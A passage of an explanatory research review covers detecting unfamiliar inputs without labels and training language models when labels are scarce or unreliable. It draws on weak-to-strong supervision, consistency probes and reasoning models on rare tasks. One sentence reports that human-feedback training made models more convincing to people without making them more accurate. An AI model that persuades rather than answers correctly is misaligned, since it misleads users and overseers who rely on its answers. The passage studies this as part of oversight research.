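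The adjacent test used the same three datasets, which cover seven facial expressions, 196 car models and 101 dishes. The supervised baseline trained on labels and treated an image as unusual if its highest class probability was low. One method without labels learned to predict how far an image had been rotated. Another used a diffusion model to fill in hidden squares and measured how far the result differed from the original. CLIPN is a version of CLIP trained to recognise when an image doesn't match a class name, and the table gives results for the best and worst of its three scoring rules.

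| Method | Expressions | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, class probability | 70.8% | 69.2% | 78.8% |
| SimCLR, nearest neighbours | 52.0% | 52.5% | 61.1% |
| SimCLR, Mahalanobis distance | 55.0% | 52.7% | 64.4% |
| Rotation, nearest neighbours | 46.1% | 51.1% | 49.7% |
| Rotation, Mahalanobis distance | 46.6% | 50.7% | 50.7% |
| Diffusion, perceptual difference | 54.7% | 53.8% | 52.9% |
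| Diffusion, squared error | 55.3% | 51.6% | 52.5% |
| CLIPN, best rule | 58.7% | 81.1% | 84.9% |
| CLIPN, worst rule | 44.2% | 65.0% | 70.9% |

The methods that used neither labels nor captions did little or no better than guessing on expressions and cars. SimCLR scored clearly above chance on food, so its representation contained some information about the dish. The supervised baseline outperformed these methods on every dataset, though its scores were modest.

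CLIPN's training captions explain much of the pattern in its results. Many photographs in its training data were captioned with a car's make and model, but pictures captioned "angry" often didn't show a face, and one showed a fist. The theorem doesn't cover CLIPN, because captions are a kind of label.

SimCLR did better on datasets whose classes look less alike. With held-out CIFAR-10 classes, it scored 77.6% and the supervised baseline scored 85.3%, though both scores varied by several points between splits. On CIFAR-100, SimCLR's better score was 70.2%, compared with 78.3% for the baseline.

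In these experiments, Yang and colleagues trained their networks on images resized to 64 × 64 pixels, and the car dataset has only 8,144 training images before any classes are held out. An unlabelled method might learn a poor representation from so little data even if the theorem did not apply.

### Detectors on large frozen models

Much larger pretrained models produced far better results. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) tested 59 pairings of a model and a detection task, 51 with images and 8 with text. The models included DINOv3, which learns from unlabelled images, and Qwen3, a family of language models. Barkley and colleagues froze each model and fitted two detectors to its representations of ordinary inputs, without class labels.

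One detector uses Mahalanobis distance, as Bundele and colleagues did on medical images. They measured it from the nearest class centre, which requires labels, whereas Barkley and colleagues used a single centre for all the data. For the representations z₁ to z_N of N ordinary inputs, the centre μ and covariance matrix C are

μ = (1/N) Σᵢ zᵢ,

C = (1/N) Σᵢ (zᵢ − μ)(zᵢ − μ)ᵀ + λI,

and the strangeness score is

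S(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ).

The small constant λ, here 0.0001, ensures that C has an inverse. Suppose a representation has two unrelated entries with variances of 100 and 1. An input 10 units from the centre in the first entry scores 10²/100 = 1, while one 10 units away in the second scores 10²/1 = 100.

The other detector, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the representations and uses it to estimate how the density changes around each one. Its statistic is

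T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / κ(z),

where s(z) is the gradient of the log density and κ(z) measures how sharply the log density curves. For a standard normal distribution with d entries, T(z) is ‖z‖²/d. Typical inputs therefore have a T close to 1, while the centre has a T of 0 despite having the highest density. ReSCOPED flags values of T that are rare among ordinary inputs, so a high density doesn't make an input pass as normal.

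The table gives AUROC for Mahalanobis distance, then for ReSCOPED. The image tasks use three sizes of DINOv3, and the text tasks use three sizes of Qwen3. ImageNet-200 has 200 of ImageNet's classes, and SSB-hard and NINCO contain similar images from other classes. CLINC150 consists of requests to a virtual assistant, including some that the assistant doesn't support. In the last row, the known texts are sentences from film reviews, and the unfamiliar texts come from other collections.

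| Known and unfamiliar inputs | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 86.4% / 86.4% | 92.3% / 91.9% | 97.0% / 96.9% |
| ImageNet-200, SSB-hard | 71.4% / 61.7% | 79.5% / 82.9% | 86.5% / 85.5% |
| ImageNet-200, NINCO | 70.0% / 61.2% | 80.0% / 83.8% | 90.8% / 91.0% |
| CLINC150, supported and unsupported requests | 85.6% / 85.6% | 86.7% / 86.1% | 90.3% / 90.0% |
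| Film reviews, other texts | 93.9% / 76.4% | 93.4% / 87.6% | 95.1% / 94.9% |

ReSCOPED on the largest DINOv3 scored 94.3% with CIFAR-100 as the known data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data. Barkley and colleagues describe this as close to the results of models fine-tuned on labels. Earlier work had considered such fine-tuning important for datasets this similar.

Larger models generally did better, and the choice of detector mattered less. The film reviews are a partial exception, because the much older BERT scored 96.5% with Mahalanobis distance, above every Qwen3 model.

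Training on labels did not consistently help or hurt detection. With Mahalanobis distance used to separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, a frozen image classifier scored 86.9% and a DINOv2 model of the same size scored 95.2%. When the task was to separate CIFAR-10 from house numbers, the classifier scored 94.2% and the DINOv2 model scored 82.9%. The two models had learned from different images, so labels may not explain these differences.

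### How far real networks compress

The theorem applies to the smallest representation that can do the training task, but ordinary training doesn't penalize a network for every bit of information it keeps. Qwen3's 4-billion-parameter model represents each request with 2,560 numbers, which leaves plenty of room for information the task doesn't require. Yang and colleagues rely on earlier work that describes deep networks as compressing their inputs, but they didn't measure compression in their own networks.

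SimCLR's 77.6% on CIFAR-10 could mean that the network compressed incompletely. It could also mean that the features used for matching images help separate the classes, in which case the theorem's independence condition doesn't hold. Yang and colleagues favour the second explanation because aeroplanes and dogs look very different, but the score is consistent with both.

A companion theorem in *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) makes the assumption easier to test. It shows that the same compression would harm supervised training when all the training images are of one kind. If they are all tissue slides, for example, the features that distinguish slides from other images don't help predict the label, so a minimal representation drops them. The network should then have trouble detecting that a photograph isn't a slide.

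A network fine-tuned on kidney tissue shows this weakness only with some detectors. At a threshold that caught 95% of images from other domains, the class-probability detector also falsely flagged 76.6% of ordinary slides, while Mahalanobis distance on the same network falsely flagged only 3.8%. The network had therefore kept much of the information that was not apparent in its class probabilities. Yang, Kar and colleagues acknowledge that full compression may not happen in practice, and that a poor detection score doesn't prove the information is missing.

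Their later study, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, measured compression more directly. It used the effective rank,

r = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of a representation's variance in direction i. Variance spread evenly over five directions gives r = 5. After supervised training on six classes of colon tissue, a network with 2,048 numbers in its representation had an effective rank of only 5.2. On six of the eight datasets, the effective rank was close to the number of training classes.

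Supervised networks can compress their representations heavily and still keep some information beyond the class labels. A direction with very little variance adds almost nothing to the effective rank, but Mahalanobis distance divides by that variance, so it can still detect an unusual value there. The choice of detector therefore matters for these networks. In Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, the best detectors for supervised classifiers varied with how tightly each class's representations clustered.

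DINOv2 seems to compress less. Its effective rank fell as the researchers fine-tuned it on labelled images from a single domain, so its representation was richer before fine-tuning. The theorem's assumption that representations are minimal is therefore doubtful for the large models Barkley and colleagues relied on.

### How much the known and unknown classes overlap

Besides incomplete compression, the choice of test data could explain the high scores in 2026. Most of the image tests took their known and unknown classes from different datasets, so a detector could use differences unrelated to the known classes. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both contain small photographs of everyday things, but Yang, Yu and Desell think they overlap much less than held-out classes of a single dataset, where the same face may appear with two expressions.

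CLINC150 comes closer to the adjacent test, since all its requests go to the same kind of assistant. But the purpose of a request affects its wording, and a language model needs to represent wording to predict text. The training task and the label therefore share features, and the theorem applies only when they don't.

Yang, Yu and Desell also tested Mahalanobis distance from a single centre, and it scored only 55.0% on expressions with SimCLR. The detector therefore doesn't explain the disagreement, most of which must come from either the representation or the choice of unknown classes.

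*Beyond the Class Subspace* helps separate these explanations by testing a large pretrained model on held-out classes. The researchers held out about a third of the classes in each of eight datasets, including tissue slides, satellite images, food and yoga poses. They also tested the same detectors on images from other domains. The table gives average AUROC with Mahalanobis distance, this time using class centres.

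| Model | Held-out classes | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, frozen | 62.3% | 99.6% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned on labels | 72.7% | 91.4% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned on labels | 72.4% | 91.2% |

The frozen model detected images from other domains almost perfectly but did little better than chance on new classes within a familiar domain, even though the detector used labels for the class centres. *Domain Feature Collapse* reports nearly the same contrast for a nearest-neighbour detector that used no labels. Averaged over ten datasets, that detector scored 65.1% on held-out classes and 99.6% on other domains.

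The high and low scores are therefore compatible, because they mostly measure performance on different tasks. Fine-tuning on labels raised DINOv2's AUROC on held-out classes by about 10 points and lowered it on other domains by about 8. The network learned to represent differences between the known classes, and some of those differences also helped with new classes. But the labels did not require the network to preserve the features that distinguish the whole dataset from other images.

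Results on ImageNet fit this account. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the known data and drew unfamiliar images from other collections. Frozen DINOv2 with a nearest-neighbour detector had an average false-alarm rate of 29.3% on four of those collections, compared with 54.2% for SigCLIP, a model trained on captions. Fine-tuning DINOv2 on ImageNet's labels made detection worse on three of the four.

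These studies tested the held-out classes with the small version of DINOv2, but not with the largest DINOv3, which gave Barkley and colleagues their best results. Going from the smallest DINOv3 to the largest raised the average Mahalanobis score on the two ImageNet-200 tasks from 70.7% to 88.7%. A larger model might also represent facial expressions or tissue types well enough to detect new ones, so 62% to 65% may not be the limit of training without labels.

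### Combining labelled and unlabelled training

A developer can use both kinds of representation, since each does well where the other does badly. *Domain Feature Collapse* describes a two-stage system in which frozen DINOv2 first rejects images unlike any in the training set, and a supervised network then checks the rest for unknown classes. With nearest-neighbour detectors in both stages, the system scored 75.8% on held-out classes and 99.2% on other domains. The supervised network alone scored 76.1% and 91.1%.

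The researchers set the first stage's threshold so that 99% of the training images would pass. This worked badly for a collection of rock photographs that included outliers such as a marble countertop. The outliers made the threshold so loose that the system had a false-alarm rate of 52.5% when it caught 95% of images from other domains. Lowering the pass rate to 98% reduced the false-alarm rate to 27.9%.

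*Beyond the Class Subspace* combines the two during training instead. It takes DINOv2's representation, removes the directions that separate the known classes, and trains a supervised network to predict both the labels and what remains. The network runs without DINOv2 after training. With Mahalanobis distance, this method raised ResNet-50's AUROC from 72.4% to 77.6% on held-out classes and from 91.2% to 95.6% on other domains.

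The improved network still detected held-out classes poorly. At a threshold that caught 95% of images from those classes, it also flagged 59% of ordinary images, down from 70%. At that rate, a hospital that had a person check every flagged scan would end up checking most of the ordinary ones.

The need for labels also depends on what counts as a mistake. Yang, Yu and Desell give the example of a system that only has to detect whether a patient has any disease. It can safely group a new disease with the known ones, without recognising it as new. The three researchers also suggest that a few labelled examples might overcome label blindness, but don't say how many it would take.

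## Language models when labels run out

A language model learns mostly by predicting the next word in unlabelled text. Developers then adjust its behaviour with a much smaller set of human labels, such as specialists' answers and preference judgements. People label most reliably when they could answer the question themselves. Even an expert may miss a serious mistake when checking a long proof or a large program.

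A language model can therefore perform poorly when an input is rare in its training text or when nobody can supply good labels for the task.

### Improbable answers

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argued that training a model to predict the next word affects how it does tasks quite different from prediction. One of their tests used rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet, so that "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". The same rule decodes any text, whether or not the text makes sense.

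"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-4 on sentences of high, medium and low probability. The high-probability sentences, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", came from an online news service. A smaller language model swapped in unlikely words to make the medium-probability sentences, such as "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" Shuffling all but the first and last words of these produced the low-probability sentences, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" When the sentences were written in a simple cipher, GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the high-probability ones and 13% of the low-probability ones. When it had to put reversed sentences back in order, it scored 97% on the high-probability ones and 53% on the low-probability ones.

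McCoy and colleagues explain the effect with Bayes' rule,

P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) × P(answer).

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the encoded text, and the second measures how probable the answer is as a piece of writing. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every wrong answer, so the second makes no difference. GPT-4 was not a perfect decoder, and when given a sentence that ended in "a bridge of their owl", it wrote "own". Suppose the encoded letters favoured "owl" by 20 to 1, but "own" was 1,000 times as likely to end such a sentence. The combined odds would then favour "own" by 50 to 1.

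GPT-4 also did worse on rare tasks than on common ones. It sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which web text mentions about 150 times less often. For numbers, web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending and 80% on descending.

Many wrong answers were fluent. In one, GPT-4 decoded a message in a rarer cipher, with a shift of 10, as the opening of Hamlet's "To be, or not to be" speech. A user who couldn't decode the message would have had little reason to suspect an error.

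### Models that reason before answering

Those figures are for a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. Newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and OpenAI's o1-preview was an early example. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1-preview decoded 92% of the most probable sentences in the cipher task and 47% of the least probable. It did nearly as well on the least probable sentences as GPT-4 did on the most probable.

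The model had much less trouble with rare tasks. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters, a far rarer task, with 99.9%. But it used many more intermediate steps for the second letters, and when all the words in a list began with the same letter, it was less accurate at sorting them into reverse alphabetical order than into alphabetical order. Reasoning seems to have made up for a task's rarity until the task became difficult.

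Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, used nonsense words to make the answers even less probable. OpenAI's GPT-4o decoded all 25 texts made of English words but only 7 of the 25 made of nonsense words. Both sets used a shift of three places, a very common form of the cipher.

Two reasoning models were also tested briefly. QwQ-32B often doubted its answers because the decoded text wasn't English, and it ran out of space before giving a final one. DeepSeek-R1 had similar doubts about the one nonsense text it received but decoded it correctly. It then failed in all five attempts to encode that text. Noticing that the text was unusual made it harder for both models to answer correctly, because they treated the strangeness as a sign of a mistake.

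Other tests from 2025 found similar weaknesses. *CipherBank* (2025), which tested several models including DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini, reports many errors in names with two of its harder ciphers. Names are hard to guess from the words around them. In *A Knapsack by Any Other Name* (2025), reasoning models' accuracy varied greatly with the wording of standard optimisation problems. When the researchers altered a textbook problem, DeepSeek-R1 named the original in 69% of cases, often to say that the new version was different.

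GPT-4o could also write a short program to solve the cipher. Musawi and Lu ran these programs and always got the right result, even for nonsense words, although the answers GPT-4o wrote alongside the programs were often wrong. They suspect that the model had memorised the code, but running it still gives the right answer, however improbable that answer is as text.

### Programming languages that few people use

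In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 programming problems and asked models to solve them in languages mostly invented as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands, and a program in Shakespeare reads like a play. The code-sharing site GitHub had 684,596 projects tagged as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare.

The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the five unusual languages, no model solved more than about 11%, even though the prompts included the language's full documentation. Adding three solved examples raised the average by only 0.8 points.

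A few months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave similar problems to coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs. Across four of the five languages, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting solved an average of 99.7% of the problems, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. The table shows GPT-5.4's results on Brainfuck under different conditions.

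| Conditions | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt, with documentation | 2.5% |
| Up to five attempts, with feedback from test runs | 6.2% |
| Agent with unlimited test runs, writing Brainfuck directly | 36% |
| Agent with unlimited test runs, free to generate Brainfuck with another program | 98.8% |

The agents' main technique was to write a Python program that generated the Brainfuck program. In one case, Opus 4.6 wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck by hand and failed the tests. It then wrote a Python generator, which produced 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck that passed. In Python, the agent could name the memory cells that a Brainfuck programmer has to track by position. Other familiar languages worked about as well. GPT-5.4 solved 79 problems with Python, 77 with JavaScript and 79 with Rust.

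The agents turned an unfamiliar task into a familiar one, and a language's rarity became a poor predictor of its difficulty. Whitespace has about a sixteenth as many GitHub projects as Brainfuck, and no model solved any problems in it without tools. With tools, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 81% of the problems in Whitespace and 5% in Brainfuck.

Advice alone didn't help the weaker agents much. When Sharma and colleagues described the strategy to Claude Sonnet 4.6, it still solved only 12 of the 80 Brainfuck problems. With a small library of helper code, it solved 64. GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 53, while Haiku 4.5 reached only 7.

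An ordinary coding test would not have shown these differences. On SWE-Bench Verified, which uses real problems from popular Python projects, GPT-5.4 scored 78.2% and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 76.8%, according to their developers. On the unusual languages, they averaged 99.7% and 11.3%, respectively. Across many image models, accuracy on shifted inputs has a roughly linear relationship with accuracy on ordinary ones, but these agents are far from following that pattern.

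All of these puzzles have answers that a program can check. Training a model is harder when nobody can check its answers.

### Learning from a weaker labeller

Preference labels help only if people can tell which answer is better. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which training on human feedback made models more convincing to people without making them more accurate.

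In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this problem by letting a small model play the part of the unreliable human. They trained the small model on true labels and had it label new examples. A larger model, the student, then learned from those imperfect labels. To see what the student could have achieved, they also trained the larger model on true labels, which gave a ceiling. Their measure is the share of the performance gap recovered,

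share = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor).

If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 78%, the student has closed 18 points of a 30-point gap, a share of 0.6. A student that copied every label would score 60%, for a share of zero. To reach 78%, a student has to answer differently from its supervisor on at least 18% of the questions.

The student here is a larger model that has already learned a great deal from unlabelled text. It may already be able to answer the questions, so the labels mainly have to indicate which task to do. This may explain the apparent conflict with the self-training results, where students copied most of their teachers' mistakes in ordinary classification.

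Students recovered much of the gap on standard language tasks, but results on chess puzzles were mixed. The method did worst on reward modelling, in which a model learns to predict which of two answers people will prefer. This is discouraging because developers use reward models to train chatbots.

On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues improved the results by encouraging the student to trust its own confident answers. Their loss has the form

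L = (1 − α) × (error against the weak label) + α × (error against the student's own more likely answer).

Suppose the weak label is "false" but the student favours "true". With the usual logarithmic loss, the student minimises its loss by giving "true" a probability of α. At α = 0, it gives up its answer, while at α = 0.75 it keeps the answer with 75% confidence. The extra term also preserves confident mistakes in this way, so it helps only when the student is mostly correct where it disagrees with the weak labels.

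A theoretical reply, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), derives limits on how well the student can do. They depend on the supervisor's accuracy and on how well calibrated its confidence is. Under certain assumptions, for tasks where the model predicts numbers or distributions, the student's error satisfies

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between them.

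Under the guarantee's assumptions, if the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the student disagrees with it at a rate of 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. Disagreement isn't useful in itself, since a student that violates the assumptions may disagree because it is wrong.

According to the same work, too much training makes the student overfit to the weak labels. A developer should therefore stop training early, but without true labels it is hard to know when.

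A large model may also learn human errors from labels more easily than it learns a small model's errors, because web text contains many human misconceptions and the large model has already been trained to reproduce them. If so, these experiments make the problem look easier than it is.

### Easy labels for hard questions

Another option is to collect labels only where people are reliable. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, trained language models on easy questions and tested them on hard ones. They used seven measures of difficulty. Six were human measures, such as the school grade a question was meant for, and the seventh was how badly a model did on the question.

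Hase and colleagues trained language models in three ways, ranging from putting solved examples in the prompt to fine-tuning a small set of added parameters. Models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. The researchers conclude that collecting easy labels can even be better than collecting hard ones, because hard labels cost more and contain more mistakes.

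This suggests that the models learned little of the subject from the labels. A model that has learned some university physics from its unlabelled text may need only a few school questions to learn how to answer in the right format. However, the researchers could only test questions with known answers. These were hard for many people, but some could answer them, so the results can't show what happens on questions that no expert can answer.

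Canavan and colleagues tested a more extreme version using a probe, a linear head trained on a language model's internal numbers, or activations. They trained the probe only on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to separate harmless sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. Its AUROC was 87% with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B but only 67% with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Another method reached 75% with the smaller model, so the probe had missed information in that model's activations.

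### Consistency in place of labels

Some methods use no labels for the task. They rely on true statements being consistent with each other. If a claim is true, its denial is false, and a model can check that the two have opposite truth values without a label for either.

Burns and colleagues used this idea in 2022 for contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Canavan and colleagues describe. For each claim, CCS gives a language model the question "Is this true?" once with the answer "Yes" and once with the answer "No", and records the activations. A probe turns them into p⁺, the probability that the "Yes" version is correct, and p⁻, the probability that the "No" version is. Training minimises

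L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second, which is small when at least one of them is close to zero, keeps the probe from outputting 50% for everything.

| Probe's behaviour | p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent and confident | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
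| Accepts both answers | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ leaves the loss unchanged, so the probe can separate true claims from false ones without showing which group is true. In their tests, Canavan and colleagues picked whichever direction gave the higher AUROC. Calculating AUROC requires true labels, so this choice gave the method a little help that a developer might not have.

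Wen and colleagues take a different approach in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). Elicitation means getting a model to give the accurate answers it is capable of. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, looks for a set of labels that don't contradict one another and that the model can predict from each other. A version for large datasets works as follows:

1. The model labels every example, and the algorithm resolves any contradictions, such as two different answers to one sum that are both marked correct.
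2. The algorithm splits the examples into groups and keeps those that could contradict each other together.
3. For each group, it trains a copy of the model on the labels of all the other groups, has that copy relabel the group, and again resolves contradictions.
4. It trains the model on the new labels and returns to step 2.

This method resembles self-training with pseudo-labels, but it starts without any human labels. Canavan and colleagues report that, for small training sets, fine-tuning on the labels it produces has matched fine-tuning on true labels.

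*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why this can work. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's answers. The more coherent a set of labels y₁ to y_N for the inputs x₁ to x_N is, the fewer bits it takes to describe:

description length = −log₂ P(y₁, …, y_N | x₁, …, x_N).

Describing random true-or-false labels for 100 claims takes 100 bits, because the model can only guess each label with a probability of 0.5. If the labels instead mark which claims are actually true, and the model uses the other labels to give each correct one a probability of 0.9, describing them takes only about 15 bits. A search for the shortest description would therefore select the true labels over random ones.

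On this account, coherence acts as a preference for simple explanations, and the pretrained model determines what counts as simple. Pretraining on vast amounts of text should make its standard of simplicity a good one. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* also notes that the whole process is semi-supervised, even though the search for coherent answers uses no labels.

### The most prominent feature

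Properties other than truth can also make labels easy to predict from one another. In the example above, suppose someone labels the 100 claims by political leaning instead, and the model predicts each label with a probability of 0.93. Describing these labels takes about 10.5 bits, less than the 15 for the true labels, so a search for coherence would return the political labels.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero CCS loss by tracking any feature with two values. Suppose each prompt mentions a character's opinion about the claim. A probe could give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 whenever the character agrees, and the reverse whenever the character disagrees. Both terms of the loss would then be zero, although the probe's outputs don't depend on whether the claim is true.

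The proof shows only that such a probe can exist, and training might still find the one that tracks knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, and in several settings the methods picked up a prominent feature other than knowledge. They expect future unsupervised methods to have the same difficulty, for example in separating what a model knows from what a character in the text believes.

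A consistency method can meet its training objective by using opinion rather than truth, much as a contrastive image model can by using colour rather than shape.

### Misleading features in 2026 tests

Critics could object that some of these early tests used artificial distractions. Canavan and colleagues built more realistic tests and tried several methods on them, including the probe trained on easy number comparisons, CCS, and prompts in which the model labels its own examples over several rounds. They used this last method in place of internal coherence maximisation because it takes less compute and earlier work had found its labels about as accurate.

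One test paired a correct solution to a school maths problem with an incorrect one. The researchers picked one at random and changed it in a way unrelated to its correctness. Adding a character who agreed with the chosen solution lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points. Extra punctuation changed the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and changing the verb tense by less than 2. The character's agreement was probably the most prominent of these features to the model.

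Another test used the methods to label public statements that differed in both accuracy and political leaning. Every method's labels matched political leaning better than factual accuracy when the model was prompted for political leaning, and nearly every method's labels still did when it was prompted for factual accuracy. The exceptions were combinations of many probes, each following a different direction in the activations.

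Training on easy labels didn't solve this problem either. A probe trained to separate true from false statements about numbers gets no examples in which truth and politics conflict, so nothing in its training teaches it to ignore politics. Adding the easy labels to CCS helped only sometimes.

### Almost all the examples from one class

Someone looking for malicious code will usually have far more harmless examples than malicious ones. Methods such as CCS assume a roughly equal mixture, partly because of how they prepare the activations. From each activation, they subtract the average for its group:

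φ̂⁺ = φ⁺ − μ⁺ and φ̂⁻ = φ⁻ − μ⁻.

Here φ⁺ and φ⁻ are the activations for the "Yes" and "No" versions, and μ⁺ and μ⁻ are their averages over the training set. Subtracting the averages should remove the difference between the words "Yes" and "No" and leave the difference between true and false.

Suppose the activation is a single number. Answering "Yes" contributes 5, a correct answer adds 1, and an incorrect answer subtracts 1, so "Yes" gives 6 for a true claim and 4 for a false one. If the training set has equal numbers of true and false claims, the average is 5, and subtracting it leaves +1 for true claims and −1 for false ones. If every claim in the set is false, the average is 4, and subtracting it leaves 0 for every claim, which removes the information about truth.

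On the maths solutions, CCS did worse when every training example was correct, as expected. But when every example was incorrect, it did at least as well as when trained on a balanced set. Canavan and colleagues find this surprising, and the simple calculation above can't explain it.

Results on computer commands were worse. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were harmless, every method that used them had an AUROC of 75% or less at separating harmless from malicious commands. The probe trained on number comparisons didn't use these examples, so it was unaffected and reached 87% with the larger model.

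A few labelled examples of the rare class can be enough to train a supervised probe. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compares training on equal numbers of rare and ordinary examples, such as five spam emails and five ordinary ones, with keeping all the ordinary examples, even if there are thousands. On emails, with one to ten examples of the rare class, keeping all the ordinary ones raised the best probes' AUROC by an average of 4.5 points and their recall, the share of spam they caught, by 9.3 points. With 50 to 150 examples, the gains were 0.0 and 1.5 points.

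The benefit mostly disappeared when the researchers tested the email probes on text messages. With one to ten spam examples, using the larger set raised AUROC by 1.2 points but lowered recall by 3.1. With 50 to 150, it lowered AUROC by 1.1 points and recall by 5.9. More ordinary emails may have helped the probes learn what ordinary emails look like, which is less useful for recognising an ordinary text message.

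### Questions without a definite answer

When a question is too hard for the model or has no objectively correct answer, a good method should give a score near the middle instead of a confident "true" or "false". Canavan and colleagues tested this by mixing maths solutions with political statements about what people ought to do.

One study measured how much of the variation in each method's scores came from the maths solutions. If a method is confident about maths and undecided about politics, nearly all the variation should come from maths. If it is equally confident about both, about 50% should. Some methods ranked correct maths solutions above incorrect ones with an AUROC of over 80%, but for every method without labels for the task, less than 60% of the variation came from maths. These methods could often identify correct maths solutions, but they were nearly as confident about the political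 questions, which had no correct answer.

One weakness of the test is that maths solutions and political statements look very different, and some methods simply separated the two sources. Canavan and colleagues also tested only Llama 3.1 models, and didn't include weak-to-strong training or methods that fine-tune the whole model. Those methods might do better, but a developer couldn't check this directly on a task that nobody can label.
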